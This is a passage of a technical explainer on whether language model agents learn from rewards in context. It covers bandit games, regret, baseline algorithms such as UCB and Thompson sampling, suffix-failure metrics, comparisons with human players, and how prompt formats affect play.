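# How well language model agents learn from gains and losses during a game

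## What it means to learn from feedback during a game

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. Training sets the network's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds. A language model agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. For example, the model writes "press the red button", the software presses it, and the model receives the result as more text.

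A language model agent's weights normally stay the same while it plays a game over many rounds. Whatever it learns about the game has to come from the prompt, where the software keeps a record of earlier choices and their outcomes. Whether the agent uses this record sensibly depends on the model and on how the experimenter sets up the game, but in many experiments researchers assume that it does.

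### The loop

The software around the model, usually called the harness, writes the rules of the game into a prompt and calls the model. The model replies with a choice. The harness passes that choice to the environment, the program that runs the game, which returns a gain or a loss. The harness then adds the choice and its outcome to the history, the record of past play inside the prompt, and calls the model again with the same rules and the updated history. One choice and its outcome make up a round, or trial.

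The prompts can be very simple. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) told the model that it was in a room with five coloured buttons, each with a fixed but unknown average reward, and that it should collect as much reward as possible in a set number of presses. After two presses, the history was two lines, "blue button, reward 1" and "green button, reward 0", and the model had to choose the next button.

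Here is an invented example with two slot machines, Red and Blue, and twenty rounds to play. After four rounds the history might look like this:

> Round 1: you chose Red. Result: +30 points.
> Round 2: you chose Red. Result: −50 points.
> Round 3: you chose Blue. Result: +5 points.
> Round 4: you chose Blue. Result: +5 points.

The model now has to choose for round 5, using only the rules and these four lines. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as drawing its action $A_t$ from a policy $\pi_\theta(S_t, C_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $S_t$ is the current situation and $C_t$ is the context, here the history. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, feedback changes $\theta$. Here $\theta$ stays constant and feedback is only added to $C_t$.

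### Learning from answers and learning from outcomes

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. In its most familiar form, the prompt contains worked examples. To get a model to sort bank customers' messages into categories, someone can put fifty messages in the prompt, each with its correct category, and then add a new one. The model is given the right answers for the fifty messages and only has to extend the pattern to the new one.

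An agent playing a game gets no right answers to learn from. The Red and Blue history shows what the agent did and what it got, but doesn't mark Blue as the correct choice in round 2. The agent has to work that out from outcomes, and it sees outcomes only for the options it tried. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as learning by "(apparent) reinforcement learning" from a record the model itself produced. The word "apparent" is apt because an agent can improve over repeated attempts without learning much from the rewards.

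Song and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that models learn from rewards. They gave models their own earlier answers with a numerical reward beside each. The tasks included simulated science experiments and arithmetic puzzles, for which they used GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that they prompted to work step by step. Answers got better as the history grew, and performance dropped when they removed the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the attempts but falsified the rewards, so that the best attempt had the worst score and the worst attempt had the best. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model instructed to return only code or a single action, improved almost as much as it did with true rewards. They then gave six small and mid-range models a fixed set of past attempts at coding problems. Of 360 pairings of a model with a problem,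 only 14 showed an improvement that depended on the rewards being true. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with false rewards, and in the other 213 it did not improve at all. Two of the six models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, were reasoning at medium effort, so reasoning alone was not enough to change the result. Kwon and colleagues did not test any very large models.

An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this. Models guessed the category of bank messages and were told only whether each guess was right. Qwen2.5-7B, answering without written reasoning, rose from 6.2% accuracy to 72.2%, and removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all of the gain. But much of the gain depended on the harness, which deleted every wrong guess from the history in the successful runs. The model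 saw only its own correct answers, so the task resembled ordinary learning from examples. When the history kept every guess, the models did not learn effectively.

The two findings are compatible. In both, models copied usefully from past attempts but made poor use of the information that an attempt had failed. This matters less for coding, since even a failed program may contain usable pieces. Kwon and colleagues found that scrambled attempts helped about as much as intact ones. A wrong category label or a one-word choice such as "Red" contains nothing worth copying. A game with a few simple options is therefore a cleaner test of learning from feedback than a coding task, because an agent that only imitates its own history will keep making the same choices.

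### Bandits, and the price of finding out

The simplest game of this type is the bandit, named after the slot machine. There are $K$ options, called arms, and each arm $a$ has an average payoff $\mu_a$ that the agent does not know. In each round $t$ the agent picks one arm $a_t$ and receives a random payoff $r_t$ whose average is $\mu_{a_t}$. Its goal is to maximize its total payoff over all rounds, and it sees only the payoffs of the arms it picks.

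That last rule creates the conflict between exploration, which is choosing an option to learn about it, and exploitation, which is choosing the option that looks best so far. Since the agent gets one choice per round, rounds spent on one usually leave fewer for the other.

Suppose Red actually wins 30 points 75% of the time and loses 50 points the other 25%. Its true average is then +10 points a round, against +5 for Blue, which always gives the same amount. In the four-round history, however, Red has averaged −10 and Blue +5. An agent that always takes the option with the better average so far will choose Blue in round 5, receive 5 points, and choose Blue again. It will never return to Red, because Blue's average will stay at +5 and Red's will stay at −10. An agent that tries Red twice has a 44% chance of at least one loss, which is enough to push Red's average below Blue's. The agent then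 misses out on 5 points, on average, in every remaining round. Bandit researchers call the running total of such losses regret.

Testing every option thoroughly before choosing one doesn't work either, because it takes too many rounds. In the harder game that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. A player would have to press each button about 48 times, or 240 presses in all, for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors, and most of their runs lasted 100 rounds. A good player therefore has to drop buttons that seem weak on incomplete evidence and be willing to return to them.

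The value of exploring depends on how many rounds are left. Psychologists study this with the Horizon task, a bandit game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reproduces the task as a text transcript for language models. The player must follow instructions for the first four choices in each game, then gets either one free choice or six. A player with one free choice may as well take the machine that looks better, because there is no later round in which to use what they learn about the other. If they have six, trying the machine they know less about can help them choose better in the remaining rounds.

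*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes bandit feedback, where the player learns only what its chosen option paid, from full information, where it also learns what the other options would have paid. An agent that does well with full information has shown that it can use evidence, but not that it would have looked for it.

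### Five abilities that can fail separately

"The agent learns from feedback" is really a claim about several abilities at once. In the Red and Blue game it would require the following:

- The model reads the history correctly. It has to recover from the four lines that Red came up twice for a total of −20 and Blue twice for +10.
- It gathers enough evidence. A machine that loses half the time would produce one loss in two presses 50% of the time, and the real Red does so 38% of the time, so the record barely separates a bad machine from a good one.
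- It reacts sensibly to losses. The −50 is information about Red. It is no reason to bet more in order to win the money back, or to rule Red out for good.
- It gives old and new feedback their proper weight. If the machines never change, round 1 counts for as much as round 4. If they do change, older rounds should count for less.
- It keeps all this up over a long game, when the history runs to hundreds of lines and the early rounds sit far back in the prompt.

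An agent can have some of these and lack others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, prompted to reason step by step) explored adequately when the harness calculated each button's average. When the prompt was otherwise identical but gave the raw list of rounds, the model permanently stopped choosing the best button in some runs. It could evidently explore, but it failed somewhere in turning the list into usable evidence. A total score would have shown only that one setup did better than the other.

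### Who depends on the assumption

People who build agents depend most directly on learning from feedback. A common design stores an agent's failed attempts in its prompt in the hope that it will try something else. Kwon and colleagues found that stored attempts had the opposite effect on one model, Qwen-3.5-9B. Without seeing a stored set of programs, the model reproduced one of them in 16% of its answers, because it tended to write those programs anyway. With the programs and their true scores in the prompt, the share was about 30%. It was still about 27% when the prompt marked every program as a total failure, and an explicit instruction to try a different direction made almost no difference.

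Psychologists rely on this assumption when they use models as experimental subjects, either in place of people or for comparison with them. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a hundred rounds of choosing between a sure zero and a gamble that paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise. The gamble loses points on average. People took it 71% of the time. The models, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning, took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the format of the history. The order of the choices suggests that the models were mostly reacting to the last round, although the rates alone would also fit the well-known human tendency to give rare events too little weight. Across four such games, between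 78% and 91% of the models' choices matched the rule "take whichever option paid more last round", compared with 67% of people's choices. After a rare loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. Both payoffs were visible after every round, so a lack of exploration cannot explain this pattern.

Evaluators go further when they infer a model's preferences or attitude to risk from its play. Games such as the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the card decks with the largest wins lose money overall, are easy to interpret this way. That interpretation is valid only if the agent knew what it was choosing between.

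### Why poor play is ambiguous

An agent may pick Blue in all of the last sixteen rounds because it dislikes large losses and is willing to give up 5 points a round to avoid them, which would be a preference rather than a mistake. It may also have misread the history, stopped sampling Red too early, or put too much weight on one bad result. The sixteen choices alone don't distinguish between these explanations. If the agent believes Red averages −10, avoiding Red is not evidence of its attitude to risk, since an agent indifferent to risk would avoid it too.

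Denrell and March (2001) named this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that returns to options that went well and avoids those that went badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps sampling the options it overrates, but not its underestimates. This bias is strongest against risky options, because their early results are more often misleading. The paper offers the effect as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risky options because they are averse to risk.

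*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows by calculation that the bias remains even if the learner never gives up on an option entirely. In its example, an option's payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they averaged below. If the first average was +1, the expected overall average after ten more draws is $2/12$, or about 0.17, so most of the effect of early luck is gone. If the first average was −1, the expected overall average after one more draw is still $-2/3$. Averaged over all possible starts, the learner's final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero even though they all calculate their averages correctly.

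According to the formal theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, a decision maker with no aversion to risk can come to prefer a sure thing over a gamble with the same expected value, even while following an optimal learning policy. If the gamble has rare large losses and frequent small gains, the same process can make the learner appear risk-seeking instead. So if a model appears risk-averse in a bandit task, that is only weak evidence that it prefers to avoid risk, even if it plays well.

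One remedy is to estimate learning and risk preference together. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used a foraging game with nine locations. Locations with larger rewards carried a higher risk of attack by a predator, and players could learn that risk only by experience. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, chose safer locations than the 764 people who had played the same game, and earned about the same per round. The researchers fitted a learning rate, roughly how far a single outcome moves the player's estimate, alongside a measure of risk preference. The model's learning rate was about half a human standard deviation above the human average (0.71 against 0.53), while its risk preference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation more cautious (0.65 against 0.74). If the fit is right, the model differs from people at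 least as much in how it learns as in its attitude to risk.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) argues that in games with several players, an analyst who assumes that a model perfectly maximises something will mistake its errors for values. The paper's procedure assumes the model may neglect later rounds, look only one step ahead, repeat its last move out of habit or sometimes choose at random, and it estimates these tendencies together with the model's preferences. This procedure predicted unseen choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning. However, it can separate mistakes from preferences only as well as its list of possible mistakes allows.

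A simpler check is to write the true payoffs into the prompt and let the agent choose again. If it switches to Red, it had probably stayed with Blue because it did not know the payoffs. If it stays with Blue, a preference for Blue becomes more likely. The comparison is imperfect because a model may treat rare events differently when it reads the odds than when it learns them by playing, as people do. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

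## Setting a standard for a reasonable choice

Judging an agent's play requires a standard. Researchers use the total reward it earns, the reward the best option would have brought, or the play of an ideal statistician, a standard algorithm, or people. The same choice can be reasonable by one standard and poor by another.

An agent plays a 100-round game with two buttons, A and B, each of which gives either 1 point or nothing. After five rounds, A has given a point in 3 of 4 tries and B in 0 of 1. The agent must now choose for round 6. The results so far make A look better, but B gives a point 70% of the time and A only 50%. The agent doesn't know these rates.

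### Reward and regret

An agent's owner usually cares about total reward, which can be calculated without knowing the true payoff rates. But total reward alone is a poor measure of how well the agent played. An agent that wins 60 of 100 rounds has done about as well as anyone could expect if the best button pays 60% of the time, but poorly if the best button pays 90% of the time.

Regret corrects for how generous the game is. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it after $T$ rounds as

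$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true average payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the true average of the arm the agent chose in round $t$. Since the formula uses true averages and not the points received, a lucky payoff doesn't lower regret directly. It can still change what the agent chooses next, so $R(T)$ varies from run to run. Researchers therefore usually report expected regret, which is the average over many runs.

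In the example, each press of A lowers the agent's expected wins by 0.2 compared with pressing B. An agent that presses A in all 95 remaining rounds gives up 19 expected wins. Its four earlier presses of A add 0.8, so its regret for the whole game is 19.8. If it switches to B in round 6 and stays there, its regret is 0.8.

Zero regret is unrealistic, because nobody can find out that B is better without trying A. For any algorithm, there is some game with $K$ arms in which expected regret is at least on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, and good algorithms do little worse than this in any game. The growth of regret over time is therefore often more informative than its level. An agent that has settled on the wrong button loses the same amount every round, while an agent that is learning loses less over time.

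Only someone who knows the true averages can calculate regret, which limits it to games that the experimenter built. Studies also calculate it differently, and their figures are comparable only if the definitions match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used two bandit tasks. In the simpler task, they drew new average payoffs for every game and averaged the regret over all the games, which is called Bayesian regret. In the other, they subtracted the payoff the player received from the highest payoff that any arm would have given in that round. By that measure, even a player who always chose the arm with the best average would build up regret through bad luck.

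### Three rules applied to one history

Since agents can't achieve zero regret, researchers often compare an agent with simple algorithms playing the same game. Three of these algorithms appear in almost every study.

The greedy rule always chooses the option with the highest average so far. A averages 0.75 and B averages 0, so it picks A. Like the player who gave up on Red, it will never go back to B, because A's average can't fall to zero. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that this trap usually makes the greedy rule's regret grow in proportion to the length of the game. Trying each option more times at the start reduces the risk only slowly. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the chance of abandoning the best option falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of initial tries per option.

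This makes the greedy rule useful as a minimum standard. If an agent does no better than the rule, there is little reason to credit it with exploration. But this standard can be high. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that greedy play on a random subset of the arms can be close to optimal when there are very many of them.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the average of each option and picks the highest total:

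$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_a$ is the average payoff of option $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. With $t = 5$, A scores $0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65$ and B scores $0 + 1.79 = 1.79$, so UCB picks B. An option can get a high score because its average payoff is high or because the agent has rarely tried it, and both are reasons to choose it.

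In Thompson sampling, the player starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believes about each option's payoff rate before the game, and updates it after every round. To choose, it draws one possible rate for each option from the updated distributions and picks the option with the highest draw. As *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out, the player therefore picks each option with exactly the probability that the option is best, given the history.

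With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an option with $s$ wins and $f$ losses has the updated distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1, f+1)$. That is $\text{Beta}(4,2)$ for A, with a mean of 2/3, and $\text{Beta}(1,2)$ for B, with a mean of 1/3. The draw for B exceeds any given value $x$ with probability $(1-x)^2$. Averaging this over the possible draws for A gives

$$P(B > A) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_A)^2\right] = \frac{2 \cdot 3}{6 \cdot 7} = \frac{1}{7}$$

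So Thompson sampling picks B one time in seven.

Different versions of UCB can also make different choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one with a smaller bonus, $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, because it tends to do well in practice. It scores A at 1.25 and B at 1.00, so it picks A.

### The exact optimum

Good algorithms do not play perfectly, so a stricter standard is the Bayesian optimum, the policy with the highest expected total reward given a prior and a number of rounds. Finding it means working backwards from the last round, where the player should take the option with the higher expected payoff. In the round before that, the player should count the immediate payoff plus the value of the new information in the last round, and so on back to the present.

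In the example, this calculation gives B less credit than UCB does. A single win for B would raise its estimated rate from 1/3 to 1/2, still below A's 2/3. B would need four wins in a row to overtake A, if A's estimate stayed the same. Trying B therefore can't help with only two rounds left, but it might with 95 left, depending on whether that is enough time to make up for what is lost while trying it.

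*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives figures that nearly answer this question. It uses the Gittins index, which is the highest average payoff per round that a player can expect from an option if the player can choose when to stop using it. Always choosing the option with the highest index is exactly optimal in a game that never ends but in which later payoffs count for less. The paper's table assumes a uniform prior and a discount of 1% per round, which gives all future rounds together about the weight of a 100-round game. The index is 0.8533 for A and 0.7005 for B, so the optimal choice is A, even though B's index exceeds its estimated rate by much more than A's does.

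*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that a version of the Gittins index adapted to games of fixed length is not exactly optimal, but finds it almost indistinguishable from the optimal strategy with two arms and few rounds.

The direct calculation is also practical for small games. Using Villar and colleagues' formula, a game with 100 rounds takes about 3.8 million steps to solve with two options and about 16 trillion with five. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports that exact solutions of the two-option game are feasible for much larger problems than researchers commonly believe. An experimenter who wants an exact standard should therefore consider a game with two options.

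The optimum still depends on the prior. Suppose the player knows that one button pays out 50% of the time and the other 70%, but not which is which. The same five rounds then leave a 27% chance that B is the better button, compared with 14% under the uniform prior. Nobody knows what prior a language model uses when the prompt only calls the payoffs "unknown", so a model that departs from the optimum may be reasoning well from different assumptions. If a study holds the model to an exact standard, the prompt should describe how the experimenter set the payoffs.

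### Why one choice proves little

The standards give different answers in round 6, but they give the same answer if the agent presses A twice more and loses both times, as the last column shows.

| Rule | A has 3 wins in 4, B has 0 in 1 | A has 3 wins in 6, B has 0 in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A (0.75 against 0) | A (0.50 against 0) |
| UCB, bonus $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$ | B (1.65 against 1.79) | B (1.31 against 1.97) |
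| UCB, bonus $\sqrt{1/n}$ | A (1.25 against 1.00) | B (0.91 against 1.00) |
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | A 86% of the time | A 72% of the time |
| Gittins index, 1% discount | A (0.8533 against 0.7005) | B (0.6952 against 0.7005) |

In round 6, a researcher could cite a respectable rule to defend either button. The Gittins index recommends A, but a player unable to explore would also press it. Two losses later, only the greedy rule always picks A. Even then, a single press of A is weak evidence of a fault, because Thompson sampling would press it 72% of the time and the two Gittins values are so close that the choice hardly matters. Counting every departure from the optimum as an error would exaggerate how badly an agent plays.

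A long series of choices is much more informative than a single one. If the chance of trying B stayed at one in seven each round, Thompson sampling would go 95 rounds without pressing B in fewer than one in a million games. An agent that regularly goes that long without pressing B is not following anything like Thompson sampling, even though each of its choices looks normal on its own.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to diagnose models from single decisions. They prepared histories of 30 rounds and had models and algorithms make the next choice. The choices depended heavily on how the history had been produced. UCB chose the least-tried button 46% of the time when the history came from random play, but only 9% of the time when it came from UCB's own play. GPT-3.5 (the June 2023 version) fell within the range of the good algorithms on these tests, both with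 and without written reasoning, though the same setups failed over whole games.

### Lucky runs

One complete game is better evidence than one choice, but it can still mislead. Suppose the greedy rule plays the example game and tries each button once. There is a 35% chance that B wins and A loses. The rule then stays with B for the rest of the game and looks like an excellent player. There is a 15% chance of the opposite, in which case it stays with A and gives up almost 20 expected wins. In the other half of games, the buttons are tied after these first tries and the outcome depends on later rounds. The policy is the same in every game, so one good result doesn't show that it is good.

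This problem is worse in easy games. If the buttons paid 80% and 20%, the greedy rule would immediately settle on the better one in 64% of games and on the worse one in only 4%, so an agent may pass such a test without being able to explore.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is not a reasoning model, played 20 bandit games of 500 rounds. The sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, was set to zero. In 18 of the 20 games, the model never chose the best arm in the second half. Across all games, it chose the best arm in 10% of rounds. Those figures fit a model that stuck to one arm in each game and happened to pick the best one twice. If so, anyone who had watched only one of those two games would have rated it a near-perfect player.

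The number of games needed to compare two players depends on the size of the difference between them. In a game of 100 rounds with payoff rates near 50%, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 5 from luck alone. If two players differ by an average of 2 wins per game, each would have to play about 50 games, or 5,000 rounds, for that difference to equal two standard errors. Differences in what the players happen to learn add more noise. Because every round requires a call to the model, Krishnamurthy and colleagues mostly ran only 10 or 20 games per setup. They concluded that they couldn't separate good players from bad ones by reward.

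*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) is a better example, with 200 runs per condition and a 95% confidence interval for each average. If half the runs fail, the margin of error on the failure rate is about 7 percentage points with 200 runs and about 31 with ten. Researchers should also draw new payoffs for each run, because a model that gives the same answer to the same prompt would otherwise repeat the same game.

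### Two signs of failure in short runs

Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced two measures that can detect bad exploration with far fewer runs than measuring reward would take. Both track which options the agent chose and leave out what it won.

The first is for agents that give up on the best option. A run $R$ has a suffix failure from round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best arm between round $t$ and the final round $T$. The suffix failure frequency is the share of $N$ runs in which this happens:

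$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{best arm never chosen in rounds } t, \ldots, T \text{ of run } R\right]$$

Researchers usually set $t = T/2$, so the measure covers the second half of the game. In the example, an agent that presses A from round 6 onwards has a suffix failure. More rounds wouldn't help such an agent, because it gets no new evidence about B.

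An agent can avoid suffix failures simply by pressing every button equally often, so a measure of this opposite fault is necessary too. Let $f_a(t,R)$ be the fraction of the first $t$ rounds of run $R$ in which the agent chose arm $a$. The minimum fraction of plays is the fraction for the least-chosen arm, averaged over runs:

$$\text{MinFrac}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \min_a f_a(t,R)$$

The share of rounds in which an agent picks its least-chosen arm can't exceed $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of arms, so researchers multiply it by $K$ to get a score from 0 to 1. An agent that alternates between A and B scores 1, and after 100 rounds it has 10 fewer expected wins than if it had always picked the better arm. An agent that pressed B once and A 99 times scores 0.02. An agent shows a uniform-like failure if its score doesn't fall as the game goes on and stays well above the scores of good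 algorithms, which means it keeps collecting evidence without using it.

Suffix failure frequency distinguishes the greedy rule from Thompson sampling and UCB much more clearly than average reward does. Gurjar and colleagues ran these standard algorithms through 1,000 games of 500 rounds each. Average rewards per round were fairly close, at 0.503 for the greedy rule, 0.548 for Thompson sampling and 0.564 for UCB, but suffix failure frequencies were 46.5%, 0% and 1.1%, respectively. If an agent fails as often as the greedy rule did, the chance of seeing no failures in ten runs is only 0.2%.

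Reward can even be misleading. In ten games of 100 rounds each, GPT-4 (June 2023, answering without reasoning) had a higher median reward than UCB, although it had suffix failures in half of the games.

Neither measure has a natural pass mark, so an experimenter has to run UCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule on the same game as the agent and compare the results. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-button game of 100 rounds, UCB had a suffix failure frequency of 2% and a rescaled minimum fraction of 0.18. Thompson sampling had 1% and 0.28, and the greedy rule had 48% and 0.05.

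The game must also suit the measures. If two arms are almost equally good, an agent can ignore the best one and lose almost no reward. If the game is very short, even a good player may not return to the best arm in the second half, and choosing the arms almost equally often may be sensible. If payoffs change over time, the best arm may change too, so the meaning of a suffix failure becomes unclear.

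### People as the standard

Psychologists and social scientists often compare models with human players instead. This comparison can test whether a model plays as well as people do and whether it plays in the same way, and a model can do either without doing the other.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, scored significantly higher than people on the Iowa Gambling Task. By the last ten rounds, both groups mostly chose the two profitable decks, but people divided their choices about equally between those decks, while each model clearly preferred one. These models would therefore be a poor substitute for human subjects, even though they scored higher.

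Zhang and colleagues measured the two things separately. To compare performance they used regret. To compare styles of play, they fitted the same formula to the choices of people, models and algorithms:

$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\left\{\beta\left[Q_k(t) + \varphi\, S_k(t) + \rho\, \mathbf{1}(a_{t-1} = k)\right]\right\}$$

$Q_k$ is the estimated payoff of arm $k$, and $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A high $\beta$ means choices follow the estimates closely, with little randomness. A high $\varphi$ means the player seeks out uncertain arms, and a high $\rho$ means it tends to repeat its last choice.

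When GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played a two-armed game of ten rounds without writing out their reasoning, they sought out uncertain arms less than people did. Yet regret differed by only about one bad choice per game between people, models and algorithms. Ten rounds were too few for the difference in strategy to affect scores much, so similar scores in a game this short are poor evidence of similar strategies.

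The choice of standard can also reverse the conclusion about a single model. By the formula above, the reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting sought out uncertain arms more than people did. The same study also fitted a formula that compares how quickly exploration declines with the rate that theory recommends for keeping regret low. By that measure, o3-mini explored too little. Both findings can be true because human behavior is not the theoretical optimum.

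People make systematic mistakes, and a model that matches them perfectly will copy those mistakes. The people in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, for instance, usually took the losing gamble. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports on a task where players had to find the one biased button out of four. People succeeded in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for an exact optimal player. Individual players also varied widely, so their average may not describe any one of them.

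People are not always the easier standard. Zhang and colleagues also used a four-armed game of 300 rounds in which the average payoffs drifted. The 31 human players had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy rule with some random choices. The usual guarantees for these algorithms assume that average payoffs stay the same, and UCB tended to commit to an arm early, as if the averages were fixed. In a game like this, an agent could beat all three algorithms and still adapt less well than an ordinary person.

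## Showing the model the game and the record of past rounds

An algorithm such as UCB receives only numbers for the arm it chose and the reward it received, while a language model receives a text written by the tester. The tester picks a story, names for the options, an order in which to list them, a format for the history and a scale for the payoffs. The tester also decides whether to hint at exploration, whether the model may reason before it answers, and how much randomness to allow in its output. Most of these choices don't change the underlying game, but they can change how a model plays it.

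### Thirty-two ways to describe five buttons

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt, with two versions of each, which makes $2^5 = 32$ designs:

- the story (buttons in a room, or advertisements on a web page)
- the framing (neutral, or with a hint to explore)
- the history (a raw list of rounds, or the number of tries and average reward for each option)
- the form of the answer (one option, or a probability for each option, from which the harness then draws)
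- reasoning (an immediate answer, or step-by-step reasoning first)

They ran many of these designs at sampling temperatures of both 0 and 1. Their main game was the harder five-button one, in which the best button's payoff rate exceeds the others' by 0.2. The models were Llama 2 13B and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

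GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the researchers tried only ten settings in the main game, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. With the most basic prompt (buttons, no hint, a raw list, an immediate answer, temperature 0), GPT-4 had suffix failures in half of its games. More rounds didn't help, as over 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds had suffix failures.

Only one setting avoided both suffix failures and uniform-like failures. It combined a hint to explore, an average for each button and step-by-step reasoning, at temperature 0. The hint only changed "You are in a room" to "You are a bandit algorithm in a room". The prompt included the request to reason twice, because GPT-4 didn't reliably write out its reasoning when asked once. Suffix failures occurred in three of ten runs with one request and none of ten with two. But even if the second request had no effect, all three failures would occur in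 the runs with one request about one time in ten by chance.

Choosing the best prompt from samples this small is also risky. A prompt with a true failure rate of 20% has an 11% chance of showing no failures in ten runs, so three or four out of 32 such prompts would show none. Krishnamurthy and colleagues addressed this by running their best prompt again in 40 new games of 200 rounds. One game had a suffix failure, or about 3%, close to UCB's 2%. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) includes a comparison that shows each language model only under its best prompt. A figure chosen that way tends to be too high unless the prompt is tested again in new runs.

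### A raw list or a table of averages

In the 40-game test, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of 40 runs with a raw list and one of 40 with averages, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. This direct evidence that summarising helped GPT-4 is weaker than people often assume, because a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe similar results from experiments by Park and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded at the same five-button game when the harness reweighted past payoffs and failed when it didn't. Harris and Slivkins have since tested how newer models cope with raw lists.

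Averages did not help when the models had to answer without reasoning. When GPT-4 saw averages but had to answer immediately, it followed the greedy rule in 99% of rounds, choosing the button with the highest average, and had suffix failures in six of ten runs. GPT-3.5 also had to answer immediately, and averages raised its suffix failure frequency from 50% to 85% over 20 runs. Averages make it easy to see which option is ahead, but this helps only a player that also considers how little it knows about the other options.

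*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found a larger effect in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which was allowed up to 150 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 100 words. The game had ten rounds and three options. In a version about planting crops, where the options had meaningless names, the model tried all three options in every run when given a summary, but only two on average when given the raw list. Its normalised regret was 0.15 with the summary and 0.38 with the list, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

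Arithmetic can't explain this result, because each option paid the same amount every time and there was nothing to average. A likelier reason is that a summary has a line for every option, including those with zero tries, while a raw list contains only what the model has already chosen. The summary therefore gives the model both the calculations and the gaps in the evidence. A test of whether a model notices those gaps by itself should use the raw list. The raw list is also necessary for testing whether a model gives less weight to old feedback, because averages discard the order of the rounds.

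Adding other helpful information to the history can make some choices worse. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, 2024) added explicit comparisons between outcomes to the prompt. Models then chose better among options they had learned about together, but worse when the options appeared in new combinations. Suppose a model learns that A pays 10 and B pays 5, and separately that C pays 100 and D pays 90. If it has mainly stored "A won" and "D lost", it may choose A over D.

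### Names that suggest an answer

*Semantic Bandits* is mainly a study of names. In the main version, the three options paid 75, 50 and 25 points. UCB1, a standard version of UCB, scored a normalised regret of 0.15, which is the score for trying each option once and then staying with the best. Trying each option once loses $0 + 25 + 50 = 75$ points compared with always choosing the best, and the most a player can lose in ten rounds is $10 \times 50 = 500$, so the normalised regret is $75/500 = 0.15$. The greedy rule would get the same score if it first tried each option once, so the game only tests whether a model tries every option and then uses the results. Choosing at random would score about 0.5.

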